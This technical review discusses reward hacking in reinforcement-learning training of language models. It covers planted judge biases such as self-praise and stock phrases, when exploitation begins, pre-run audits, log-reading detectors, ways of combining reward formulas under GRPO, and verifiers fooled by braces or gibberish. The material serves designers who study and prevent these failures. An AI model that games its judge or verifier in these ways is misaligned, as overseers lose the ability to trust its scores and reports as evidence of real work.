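Empty answers are either accepted or rejected. A biased judge of reasoning more often adds a little to the score of a response that also has real merit. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a training environment, to study this case. One judge scores each response against a list of criteria, which gives the "clean" score, and a second judge checks for one planted feature. The reward is

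reward = clean score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The planted features were a particular word or phrase, a polite or friendly tone, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering medical questions (HealthBench). Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B and scored whole responses, not reasoning traces. The clean score also comes from a language model, though in a small check by two of the researchers it differed from human scores by only 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

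They dated onset to the first step when the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. Because any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and took the most frequent result. Six of the eight settings led to reward hacking.

| Task | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
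| HealthBench | Phrase | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Word | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Wang and colleagues call the time to onset the bias's *discoverability*, and explain it by how strongly the feature is associated with success at the task. The odds ratio over the first 60 steps measures this association. If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain a phrase, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio above 1 means the feature appears more often in successful responses, so training on the clean score alone would already make it more common, while with a ratio below 1 that training would discourage it. In the table, the three features with the highest ratios are also the three the policy exploited earliest.

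This account is plausible, but it rests on only six runs. The researchers repeated two of the settings with smaller and larger bonuses and concluded that the relationship still held, but their figures don't clearly support that. With a bonus of 0.3, format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the phrase on HealthBench (0.88 versus 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 versus step 133). With a bonus of 1, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87, and the onsets were steps 262 and 70.

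The policy's propensity to write a feature may explain as much of the hacking as the odds ratio does. The second judge is meant to reward the feature wherever it appears, so exposure depends almost entirely on how often the policy writes it. Wang and colleagues do not report this frequency for each feature, but they suspect that the two settings without hacking, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, had none because the features were rare there. Both explanations can be true, because a feature that accompanies good responses will become more common, and so more exposed, as the policy improves.

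Once hacking has begun, its speed depends on what the researchers call *exploitability*, which they measured by asking the untrained policy to produce each feature on request. The policy succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% for the three-part format. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly. Its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus, while the HealthBench phrase rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

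Policies that started reward hacking earlier did not necessarily end up worse. The policy trained with self-praise on HealthBench did not start until step 460, yet it finished at 36.1 on that benchmark, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained on the clean score and 42.8 for the untrained model. Such damage may not show up on general benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark scored by a language model, the policy trained with self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, about the same as the untrained model's 10.3.

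On-topic filler seems likely to be both discoverable and exploitable. Good reasoning traces mention the question's terms, so training with even a sound judge would make such mentions more common, and any language model can write them. No one has measured this for a relevance judge, but based on both of Wang and colleagues' measures, we should expect hacking to start early and spread quickly.

### Policies that think before they answer

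A policy that writes a reasoning trace may also find an exploit sooner than one that answers directly. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same general requests, one that wrote out its thoughts first and one that did not. A reward model scored only the visible response. To make the reward model easy to exploit, the researchers added half a standard deviation to the reward of any response containing the word "absolutely".

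| Training step | Responses with the word, no thinking | Responses with the word, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The thinking policy got there about 30 steps earlier, even though it started with the lower propensity. The bonus was the same for both, so we would have expected the opposite order based on exposure. Exposure can be used to rank the exploits available to one policy, but this result suggests it isn't reliable for comparing two policies that learn in different ways. Perhaps a policy that plans its reply can settle on a style in the trace and then apply it consistently. Bhaskar and colleagues don't test any explanation, and the result may be partly due to chance because it comes from one comparison with one word.

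They also looked for signs of hacking with the unmodified reward model. Responses from both policies grew by about 170 words. The policy without thinking added more bullet points (6.8 per response, compared with 3.1). The thinking policy increased more in its use of closing questions meant to keep the user talking (23 percentage points, compared with 18) and in praise for its own answer (22 points, compared with 11). Bullet points are easier to count than self-praise, so if this pattern is general, a thinking policy's exploits would be harder to catch with simple rules.

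Nothing in this experiment scored the trace. When a judge reads it, the policy has far more text in which to place a rewarded phrase. This might speed up discovery further, but that is a guess.

Other training settings also affect when hacking begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which policies with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to write code and could cheat on the tests. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses cheated. Policies that cheated more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner. With the starting policy fixed, changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of responses per prompt shifted onset substantially. More responses per prompt made onset earlier, and presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse.

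This limits what exposure can predict but doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within the same run and kept the training settings fixed. A designer can use exposure to decide which flaw to fix first, but predicting when reward hacking will start under new training settings also requires evidence from runs with different settings.

### Auditing before a run

An audit starts with a list of suspected exploits, drawn from earlier studies and from reading the starting policy's highest-scoring outputs. The designer then samples the policy on the training prompts. Lyu and colleagues found that 4,000 samples were enough. If a pattern never appears in that many, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, so it can be rewarded at most about 0.19 times per step. That is a tenth of the lowest exposure at which they saw exploitation in the main runs.

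An audit must run the judge with the same prompt, settings and answer-extraction code as training. It should also test the actual strings that the policy writes, because within one family of similar exploits, the acceptance rate for a single string differed from the family's average by up to 67 percentage points. The audits took about 12 hours on one modest graphics processor, compared with about 175 GPU hours for the main experiment.

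A relevance judge that gives graded scores has no acceptance rate, but the refined score can be adapted by multiplying the share of traces that have a feature by the number of standard deviations the feature adds to a trace's score within its group. If 5% of traces restate the question at length and gain two standard deviations, while 40% use headings and gain 0.3, the products are 0.10 and 0.12. The mild bias towards headings would then be slightly more urgent than the strong bias towards restatement. Lyu and colleagues tested only judges that accept or reject, so this version is untested.

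Designers can also choose training settings that delay hacking. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the chances of a correct, cheating or other response to each prompt, and learns from earlier runs how those chances change. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted the median onset of hacking for eight new training recipes with the larger one. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when they estimated the onset from five real runs of each recipe. When they used the simulator to choose the order of the prompts, they could train 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

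The simulator needs earlier runs on the same prompts with the cheating already labelled, and exposure needs a list of suspected exploits. Neither method can identify an exploit that nobody has thought of, so the output is still worth reading even when an audit finds nothing.

### Reading the logs during a run

The judge's average score rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge's weaknesses, so the score alone can't show which is happening. Designers who have a gold measure can check a sample of outputs against it, as Lyu and colleagues did every 10 steps. Many tasks that need a judge have no gold measure, so designers have to look for evidence in how the outputs change.

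Wang and colleagues built an agent to look for these changes. It reads a training log containing only the step, the prompt, the response, the total score and the criteria, so it can't see the planted bonus. It compares early and late responses, identifies a possible shortcut, measures how common that shortcut is at different steps, and narrows down when it started becoming more common. The researchers tested the agent, Claude Code (a general coding agent) and a simple monitor on the six runs with reward hacking. The monitor examined three responses and their reasoning traces at each of 16 fixed steps.

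| Detector | Total error over six runs (steps) | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code, using Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, using Sonnet | 269 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, using Opus | 274 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code, using Haiku | 420 | 0 | $0.46 |
| Fixed-step monitor | 217 (three runs) | 3 | $0.003 |

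The agent was off by 20 steps on average. It did better than Claude Code with the same underlying model, which suggests that the search procedure helps. The fixed-step monitor did badly, probably because it judged each step separately. For example, a friendly closing line looks innocent in one medical answer and becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in nearly all of them.

All six runs contained reward hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. The agent was better at finding when the hacking began than what caused it. On the HealthBench run with a planted phrase, it dated the onset to within five steps but labelled the problem as growing length. A designer who acted on that label might have added a length penalty and left the real bias in place.

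People can follow the same procedure by hand. Reading only the latest outputs shows that something has gone wrong but not when it began. In an early trial, a version of the agent that compared mainly the first and last checkpoints put the start at step 631 instead of 116. Wang and colleagues recommend looking for early outputs where the suspected shortcut is rare, a stretch of training where it rises sharply, and later outputs where the judge still rewards it.

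Takeovers are a reason to repeat the exposure audit during the run, because the policy's typical outputs change and so does the average score that an exploit has to exceed. A pattern too rare to matter at step 0 may be common by step 200, and the audit should compare that pattern's score with the policy's current average. Designers can use the results to stop the run or repair the judge. Feeding a detector's results back into the reward is riskier, since the policy can then learn to evade the detector.

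## Combining the reasoning score with the answer reward

When a rule or program can check a task's answers, designers rarely train on a judge's score alone. They combine the reasoning score with the answer reward, hoping that the answer reward will limit the damage if the policy learns to exploit the reasoning score. How well this works depends on the formula that combines them and on how GRPO then processes the combined reward.

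### Four rules and four traces

Let a be the answer reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s be the judge's score for the reasoning trace, from 0 to 1. A designer could combine them in at least four ways:

- **Weighted sum:** a + ws, where w is a small weight such as 0.3
- **Maximum:** the larger of a and s
- **Product:** a × s
- **Gate:** a + was, which adds the reasoning score only if the answer is right

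Suppose the policy writes four responses to the tank problem. The first calculates 12 − 4 = 8 and 240 / 8 = 30. The second says only that the answer is clear from the numbers, and gives 30. The third is the padded trace from the first section, which ends in 20. The fourth subtracts 12 from 240 and answers 228. The judge overrates talk about the question, so it gives the padded trace the highest score. The table shows each response's reward with w = 0.3 and its advantage within this group of four.

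| Trace | Reasoning score | Weighted sum | Maximum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and sound | 0.8 | 1.24 (+1.03) | 1.00 (+0.58) | 0.80 (+1.49) | 1.24 (+1.02) |
| Right and empty | 0.1 | 1.03 (+0.66) | 1.00 (+0.58) | 0.10 (−0.32) | 1.03 (+0.70) |
| Wrong and fluent | 0.9 | 0.27 (−0.66) | 0.90 (+0.32) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.86) |
| Wrong and poor | 0.2 | 0.06 (−1.03) | 0.20 (−1.49) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.86) |

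Taking the maximum of the two scores is the worst of these rules for reward hacking. It reinforces the fluent wrong trace and gives the sound trace and the empty one the same reward. It might make sense if the answer check often rejected right answers and the judge's score could restore their reward, but then the judge would have to be more reliable than the answer check.

A weighted sum rewards every right answer more than every wrong one as long as w, the weight on the reasoning score, is below 1. It also gives partial credit to a good attempt that ends in a small slip, which is useful on hard problems, but fluent, wrong reasoning can get the same credit. A gate that counts the reasoning score only when the answer is right removes the partial credit in both cases.

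The product is the only rule here that discourages the right but empty trace, but it also makes the reward depend most on the judge. If the judge wrongly gave the sound trace 0.1, the policy would lose almost the whole reward for a correct derivation under the product, but only 0.21 of 1.24 under the gate.

### When all the answers are wrong, or all are right

The table describes a group with both right and wrong answers. A policy that solves a problem 10% of the time will get no right answer in 43% of its groups of eight, and the weighted sum behaves very differently in those groups.

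If every a is 0, the reward for response i is wsᵢ. Let m be the mean of the reasoning scores and σ their standard deviation. The mean reward is wm and its standard deviation is wσ, so the advantage is

Aᵢ = (wsᵢ − wm) / (wσ) = (sᵢ − m) / σ

The weight w cancels when every answer in the group is wrong. If seven wrong traces score 0.5 and a padded wrong one scores 0.9, the padded trace gets an advantage of 2.47 whether w is 0.3 or 0.001. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only if the weight is extremely small.) If one of the seven had been right, the padded trace's advantage would be −0.06 with w = 0.3. A small weight chosen as a precaution therefore gives the intended protection in mixed groups but none in groups without a right answer.

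Groups with no right answer come mostly from hard problems, where Lyu and colleagues also saw policies exploit judges that checked answers. One remedy is to skip these groups. Another is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which would reduce the padded trace's advantage from 2.47 to about 0.11. Multiplying the reasoning score by the answer reward, or counting it only when the answer is right, also works because every reward in the group is then 0.

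But the product and the gate have the same weakness in groups where every answer is right. The product becomes sᵢ and the gate becomes 1 + wsᵢ. Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes w, so the advantage is again (sᵢ − m) / σ. An answer reward alone would provide no learning signal in such a group, so with a product or a gate, the judge's scores determine the whole update. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time will produce such a group 43% of the time.

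| Rule | Every answer wrong | Every answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward alone | No update | No update |
| Weighted sum | Judge decides | Judge decides |
| Maximum | Judge decides | No update |
| Product | No update | Judge decides |
| Gate | No update | Judge decides |

Optimizing for the judge's score on easy problems is probably less harmful, because every reinforced trace at least reached the right answer. However, the policy uses the same weights for easy and hard problems. It could learn to restate the question at length where this does no harm, then do the same where it needs the space to calculate. A designer could use a gate and also skip groups where every answer is right. The judge would then only rank right answers within mixed groups, and would no longer help distinguish sound derivations from remembered answers on problems the policy always solves.

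### Products and gates in practice

*SAIL-RL* uses a product to train SAIL-VL2, an eight-billion-parameter model that reads images and text:

R = 0.9 × (D × T × A) + 0.1 × F

Here A is the answer reward and F rewards the correct format. D is 1 if the policy correctly decided whether the question needed reasoning, and 0 if not. T, the reasoning score, is the average of three yes-or-no checks that Gemini 2.5 Pro makes on the trace: whether its logic is valid, whether its claims agree with the image, the question and general knowledge, and whether the answer follows from it.

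The paper overstates when it describes the product as a logical AND gate that makes shortcuts impossible, because T can be one third or two thirds. A right answer whose trace passes one check gets 0.9/3 + 0.1, or 0.4, while a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1. SAIL-RL samples five responses per question. If the other four are wrong, the right answer with poor reasoning has an advantage of 1.79, the same as if its reasoning were flawless, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the discount. In such a group, the product blocks a lucky guess only if the trace fails all three checks, and a trace that merely restates the question would probably pass the check on factual claims.

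The product still did better than an average of D, T and A. The table gives scores on two sets of math and logic problems with images and on MMMU, a test of college-level subjects.

| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 47.3 | 61.4 | not reported |
| Average | 46.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Product | 49.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

On the two tests with all three figures, averaging in the reasoning score did slightly worse than leaving it out. *SAIL-RL* attributes this to reward hacking, since a policy could make up for a poor trace with a right answer. This isn't convincing, because rewarding only the answer allows that even more freely and did better. The average may have done worse because it cuts the answer's share of the reward to a third, which gives the policy less incentive to get answers right. A weighted sum with a larger share for the answer would have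 been a fairer comparison.

The yes-or-no format seems to matter as much as the product. When the judge gave scores anywhere between 0 and 1, LogicVista fell from 63.8 to 59.4 and MMMU from 66.1 to 62.8. The paper attributes this to judges being unable to tell a 0.7 from a 0.8 consistently. Such noise is harmful under GRPO because it can decide how responses in a group rank when their answers all earn the same reward, whereas yes-or-no checks leave more of them tied.

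During training, the three scores rose steadily, while a policy trained on answers alone increasingly gave answers that didn't follow from its reasoning. These scores come from the judge used in training, so the accuracy gains are better evidence that the reasoning became more useful. Accuracy on four reasoning tests was 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than with the answer reward alone.

*Posterior-GRPO* (2025) applies a gate to programming. A reward model scores the reasoning for qualities such as factual accuracy, logical rigour and coherence, but the score counts only if the program passes its tests. In the notation above, the reward includes a × s instead of s. The paper introduces the gate to prevent reward hacking, and reports a 4.5% improvement over training on test results alone. A gate works well for programming because it is harder to pass tests by luck than to guess the answer to a multiple-choice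 question. When a program does pass by luck, the gate still rewards its reasoning.

The gate that Wei and colleagues tried did not help, probably because their judge saw the correct answer, so its score added little beyond the answer check.

### Turning the score down

Designers can instead keep the weighted sum and reduce the weight when the judge looks unreliable. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model for images and text with the reward

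R = a + γ × 0.3 × e^(−t/T) × s

where t is the current training step and T is the total, 1,500. The exponential factor is a form of annealing, a gradual reduction over the run. The *trust weight* γ depends on the group. If the right answers have an average reasoning score at least as high as the wrong ones, γ is 1. Otherwise, γ = e^(μc − μw), where μc is the average score for the right answers and μw for the wrong ones.

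A three-billion-parameter judge model reads the question and the reasoning trace and assigns s, a score for the quality of the trace regardless of the answer. Fan and colleagues trained it on 156,703 traces that a much larger model had labelled for logic, valid methods, errors, consistent language and redundancy. They had good reason not to trust it fully, since it was right 48.6% of the time on VLRewardBench, a public test of such judges, though this was still better than GPT-4o-mini. In one example, it gave 0.8 to a trace that identified six key points and 0 to one that identified eight.

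In another example, about splitting a restaurant bill, a trace with an arithmetic error scored 0.7, more than a correct trace, and the group's trust weight was 0.74. The tank group in the first section has the same trust weight, since its seven right traces score 0.6 and its wrong one scores 0.9. At the start of training, the weight would cut the wrong trace's bonus from 0.27 to 0.20. But the advantages would stay at 0.35 and −2.47, because the group has only two different rewards and GRPO rescales the gap between them. The trust weight changes the update only when scores also differ among the right answers or among the wrong ones.

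Neither factor can reduce the judge's weight to zero. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the trust weight γ is never below e⁻¹ (about 0.37), and the annealing factor also ends at 0.37. At the last step, when the judge is at its most misleading, the reasoning score still has a weight of 0.04. That is small in a group with both right and wrong answers, but the weight is the same for every response in a group, so it cancels when all the answers are wrong. In such a group γ is also undefined, because there are no right answers to average. The cancellation is exact for numerical and multiple-choice questions. For the free-text questions in the training data, a similarity measure gives partial credit, so the answers usually differ a little in reward.

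The trust weight also can't detect a bias that affects right and wrong traces equally. If the policy learns to pad every trace, both averages rise together and γ stays at 1. When the group has only one right answer, μc is a single score, so chance can lower γ as easily as bias can.

| Test | Answer reward only | Score added, fixed weight | Score with annealing | Annealing and trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
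| MathVista | 69.9 | 67.4 | 70.2 | 71.3 |
| MathVerse | 45.3 | 46.3 | 47.8 | 48.8 |
| MMMU | 58.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 61.3 |
| ChartQA | 87.2 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| MMBench | 83.4 | 82.6 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| MMStar | 65.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.7 |

With a fixed weight, adding the score made the model worse on five of these six tests. (On a seventh, MME, every version with the score beat the answer reward alone.) Annealing recovered most of the loss, and the trust weight added another 0.7 to 1.7 points. No run used the trust weight without annealing, so the trust weight's effect on its own is unclear.

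Fan and colleagues suggest that the policy over-exploited the judge when the weight was fixed. The results fit that explanation, but they could also mean that the judge was inaccurate and pushed the policy in random directions. The team did not check the traces for signs of gaming. The shape of the annealing schedule made a small difference. A linear decline over the same range scored 70.2 on MathVista and 84.1 on MMBench, about a point below the exponential decline.

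### Paying for reasoning that helps another model

All of these rules assume that a high-scoring trace next to a right answer deserves credit for it. *Correct Is Not Enough* tests this directly in a system called TraceLift. The policy writes only the reasoning. A second language model, the *executor*, whose weights never change, reads the problem and the reasoning and produces the answer or program. The executor also attempts the problem without the reasoning, and the difference in its success rate is the *uplift* u. The reward is

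R = 0.5V + 0.5 × s × u

where V is 1 if the executor's answer passes the check and s is a trained judge's score for the reasoning. To estimate the uplift, the executor makes three attempts with the reasoning and three without it.

Suppose the executor solves the tank problem once in three attempts without help. With the sound trace it succeeds every time, so u is 0.67 and, with s = 0.8, the reward is 0.77. With the padded trace it still succeeds once in three, so u is 0 and the judge's score of 0.9 adds nothing to the reward. A confident trace that leaves out the leak makes the executor fail every time, so u is −0.33. If the judge gives that trace 0.9, its reward is −0.15, while a clumsy version that scores 0.2 gets −0.03, so good style increases the penalty for a misleading trace.

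Multiplying by the uplift also removes much of the problem with uniform groups. If the executor always fails or always succeeds, both alone and with every trace, the uplift is 0, so every reward is 0 and the judge has no influence. The judge's score still determines the ranking when the executor needs help and every trace helps equally, but in that case it is reasonable to prefer the better-written trace.

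The policy could still write the answer into its reasoning for the executor to copy. The uplift would be high, so only a low reasoning score could discourage this. In the tank example, a trace containing only "30" with a reasoning score of 0.1 would get a reward of about 0.53, which is less than the sound trace gets but far more than any failure.

In tests with three model families, TraceLift beat training on the executor's success alone by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points on programming, averaged over three runs. The table shows how changing parts of the reward affected the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

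| Reward for the reasoning | Programs that passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Executor's success only | 52.3 |
| Success plus the judge's score, without uplift | 51.6 |
| Score times uplift, without success | 52.7 |
| Full reward, with an untrained judge | 51.5 |
| Full reward | 54.9 |

The weighted sum in the second row did slightly worse than no judge at all, much as in the other two studies. Because the differences are small, that agreement is more persuasive than any single result. When the executor made five attempts instead of three, the full reward's figure fell to 53.2. The paper suggests that the extra averaging blurred useful contrasts, but a more accurate estimate shouldn't normally hurt, and chance is at least as likely an explanation. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.5 points when training adjusted a small set of added weights and 1.8 points when training adjusted the whole model.

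The untrained judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a list of criteria in its prompt. It gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 traces. The paper's lemma about constant scores explains why such a judge is useless. Let q be the executor's chance of success with a given trace, q₀ its chance without one, and c the score that every trace receives. The expected reward is then

0.5q + 0.5c(q − q₀) = 0.5(1 + c)q − 0.5cq₀

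For a given problem, q₀ is the same for every trace, so the last term drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. The remaining term is q multiplied by a positive constant, which ranks the traces in the same order as the executor's success would. A saturated judge's high scores can therefore look harmless in the logs while the designer pays for scores that don't affect the ranking.

The trained judge was better at telling sound traces from flawed ones, at least on examples like those it had learned from. The researchers built its training data by planting errors in copies of sound traces. On held-out school arithmetic problems, the judge ranked the sound trace above a flawed one 99% of the time, even when the flawed trace was several times longer and full of generic filler. The judge also doesn't seem to have encouraged padding. Late in training, TraceLift's reasoning averaged 136 tokens, compared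 with 166 for the policy trained on the executor's success alone.

A judge that scored only relevance would have given most of the flawed traces in this data a high score. About 86% of the maths traces had a planted error, yet 75% of all the traces were rated good or strong for understanding the problem. For supporting the answer, 84% were rated in the two lowest of five classes. The planted errors were meant to keep the traces on topic, which exaggerates the contrast between the two ratings.

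### Scores for each step

A judge can also score every step of a trace, and the designer then has to combine the step scores into one number, whether or not that number is later combined with the answer reward. If the scores are added up, each extra step with a positive score increases the total. Designers may still choose a sum because reinforcement learning usually treats the value of an action as the sum of the rewards that follow it. For example, if the judge gives 0.8 to each step of a sound derivation, 0.9 to a harmless remark such as "the tank holds 240 litres", and 0.1 to a wrong calculation, then adding any of these steps increases the total, even the wrong calculation.

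| Trace | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Three sound steps and five remarks | 6.9 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| Five remarks and a wrong calculation | 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.1 |
| Five remarks only | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

When the step scores are summed, five trivial remarks and a mistake score higher than the sound derivation. The step-scoring version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* reduces this effect by normalising the scores before summing them, so a below-average step lowers the total. But a trivial remark is rarely wrong and may well score above average, in which case it raises the advantage of its own tokens and of every token before it.

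In 2024, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* reported that policies earned high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, and that training with some step scorers produced a worse model than rewarding only the right answer. The paper proposed capping the reward for good steps and rewarding the difference between neighbouring steps, so that adding steps no longer increased the total reward. Fan and colleagues had their judge score the whole trace partly to avoid this problem.

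*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes PURE, a method that defines the value at each step as the lowest score among that step and all later ones, instead of their sum. If three steps score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, their values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The policy gets no credit for the good opening that led to the mistake, and filler can't make up for the mistake. In the paper's experiments, training with sums collapsed almost immediately, while PURE matched the performance of training on checked answers with about 30% as many training steps.

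Using the minimum removes the reward for adding steps, but it encourages the model to avoid them. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest trace is a short one in which nothing can go wrong. In the table, the five remarks with no calculation get the best minimum, and a single remark would score just as well. Noise in the judge's scores makes this worse. If every step deserves 0.8 and the scores vary randomly around that with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected minimum is about 0.72 for three steps and 0.65 for ten, so a longer derivation gets a lower reward even when its steps are equally good.

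An answer reward counteracts this, because a trace that never calculates anything will rarely end in the right number. The best model in *Stop Summation* was trained on step scores combined with checked answers for only a tenth of the problems. It reached 82.5% on AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, and the added answers further reduced reward hacking. A small number of reliable answers may do more to prevent reward hacking than a better way of adding up the step scores.

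## What external verifiers check and what they miss

An answer reward can constrain a judge only if the verifier grades the answers correctly. Verifiers make mistakes too, and even a correct grade may give no information about the reasoning.

### Four kinds of verifier

A verifier can be an answer-matching rule, a set of program tests, a proof checker or a trained model. A proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A trained model, usually a language model, can compare the policy's answer with a reference.

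| Verifier | What a pass certifies | What a pass shows about the reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rule | The answer has the same form or value as the reference | Nothing |
| Executed code or tests | The program gave the expected output on the inputs tried | Nothing |
| Proof checker | The formal proof establishes the formal statement | Nothing, unless the trace is the proof |
| Trained model | The model predicts that the answer matches the reference | Nothing, if it reads only the answer |

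Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) note in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that a finite set of tests can't establish that a program is correct on every input. For example, if the task were to write a program that calculates filling times, a program that always returns 30 would pass a test that uses only the figures in the tank problem.

Of these verifiers, only a proof checker certifies a derivation, but someone must first translate the question into a formal statement. If the translation omits the tank's leak, the checker will accept a valid proof that the tank fills in 20 minutes. The check also does not cover any informal notes the policy writes before the proof. A language model can grade the reasoning in an ordinary written proof, but it then has the same weaknesses as any other language model judge.

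### Right answers in unusual forms

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often rule-based and model-based verifiers misjudge whether a final answer matches the reference. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o to label each answer as matching or not. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a kappa of 0.93). The verifiers compared final answers, so the results don't show how well a model assesses reasoning.

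When a rule accepted an answer, the answer was almost always right. But rules often rejected right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the reference was π/4. On responses from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, a rule that mainly matched strings accepted 86% of the right answers on average. Two rules that could interpret mathematical notation accepted 92% and 93%. On a more varied set of science questions, the three rules accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers.

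Recall also fell as the answering models became stronger. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to have more complicated forms. A rule that works well early in training may therefore reject more correct answers later.

To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier. A rule checks each answer first, and a language model rechecks only the ones the rule rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepscaleR, one of the four mathematics sets, and varied the verifier's language model. The table gives each verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall, both measured before training, and the trained model's best average score on six mathematics tests.

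| Verifier | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Policy's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 99.5 | 93.5 | 55.0 |
| Rule and an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model | 98.6 | 96.8 | 57.3 |
| Rule and the same model, fine-tuned to verify answers | 98.3 | 97.3 | 55.6 |
| Rule and General-Verifier | 99.4 | 98.7 | 57.0 |

Before training, the fine-tuned model looked about as good as the off-the-shelf one, but the policy learned to exploit it. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's rating of the policy fell. The policy was answering with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish, and its accuracy on the tests then collapsed.

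The same fine-tuned verifier failed on other data. With training on a second mathematics set, the policy scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rule alone. On science questions it scored 35.9, slightly below its 36.4 before training. The rule alone gave 41.4 on those questions, and the hybrid with General-Verifier gave 45.0.

Lyu and colleagues had to prime their policy to write braces, but this policy discovered them unaided. At 8,192 responses per iteration, it had produced about 3.7 million by iteration 450, not far from the 2.8 million that their onset formula implies for an unprimed policy. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the policies and verifiers were different, but it's a reason not to be very reassured by a short run without hacking.

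It is less clear why the policy exploited the small fine-tuned model but not the small off-the-shelf one. Huang and colleagues tested both with 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. The fine-tuned model accepted empty symbols more often (29.5% compared with 23.6%), but the off-the-shelf model accepted gibberish more often (20.8% compared with 10.6%). The researchers suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf model. That seems unlikely, because writing a brace takes no more skill for one verifier than for another. More plausibly, the fine-tuned model accepted one string nearly every time, which would have given that string much more exposure but would not show in the averages. Chance could also explain the difference.

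The two xVerify models, which give a verdict without reasoning first, were the most robust verifiers in these tests. The larger one accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers in any of six representative categories. Throughout a training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Huang and colleagues recommend such verifiers because they produce no intermediate reasoning that a fake answer could influence.

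That may be part of the reason, but Qwen2.5-72B does write out its reasoning, and it accepted at most 1.3% in the same categories. The difference in prompts probably explains much of why Zhao and colleagues found the same model so easy to fool. For models without special training, Huang and colleagues usually used a prompt that left out the question, which had also helped in the earlier tests, and included an instruction to reject nonsense.

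### Random errors and systematic errors

A rule that wrongly rejects 45° makes the same error every time, so the policy can adapt by writing π/4. Such false rejections slow learning somewhat but don't reward bad answers. False acceptances are more dangerous because they reward the policy for producing more of whatever triggered them.

Training can tolerate many verifier errors if they are random. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and corrupted some of the test results. In the main experiment, they flipped all the results for a group of responses with probability p, so every pass became a fail and every fail became a pass. They scored the trained model on 90 other problems with uncorrupted tests.

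Without corruption, the policy scored 89.0% late in training. With up to 20% of groups reversed, it stayed within one percentage point of that score. It lost 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 at 30%, and performance dropped substantially when 40% or more were reversed. These are averages over a few runs. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be more than one point.

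The arithmetic explains why the policy can still learn. Reversing a group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage. If A is the correct advantage, the expected one is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

With p = 0.2, the average push is 60% as strong as it should be but still in the right direction. The exact result leaves out format penalties and the cap on the size of an update.

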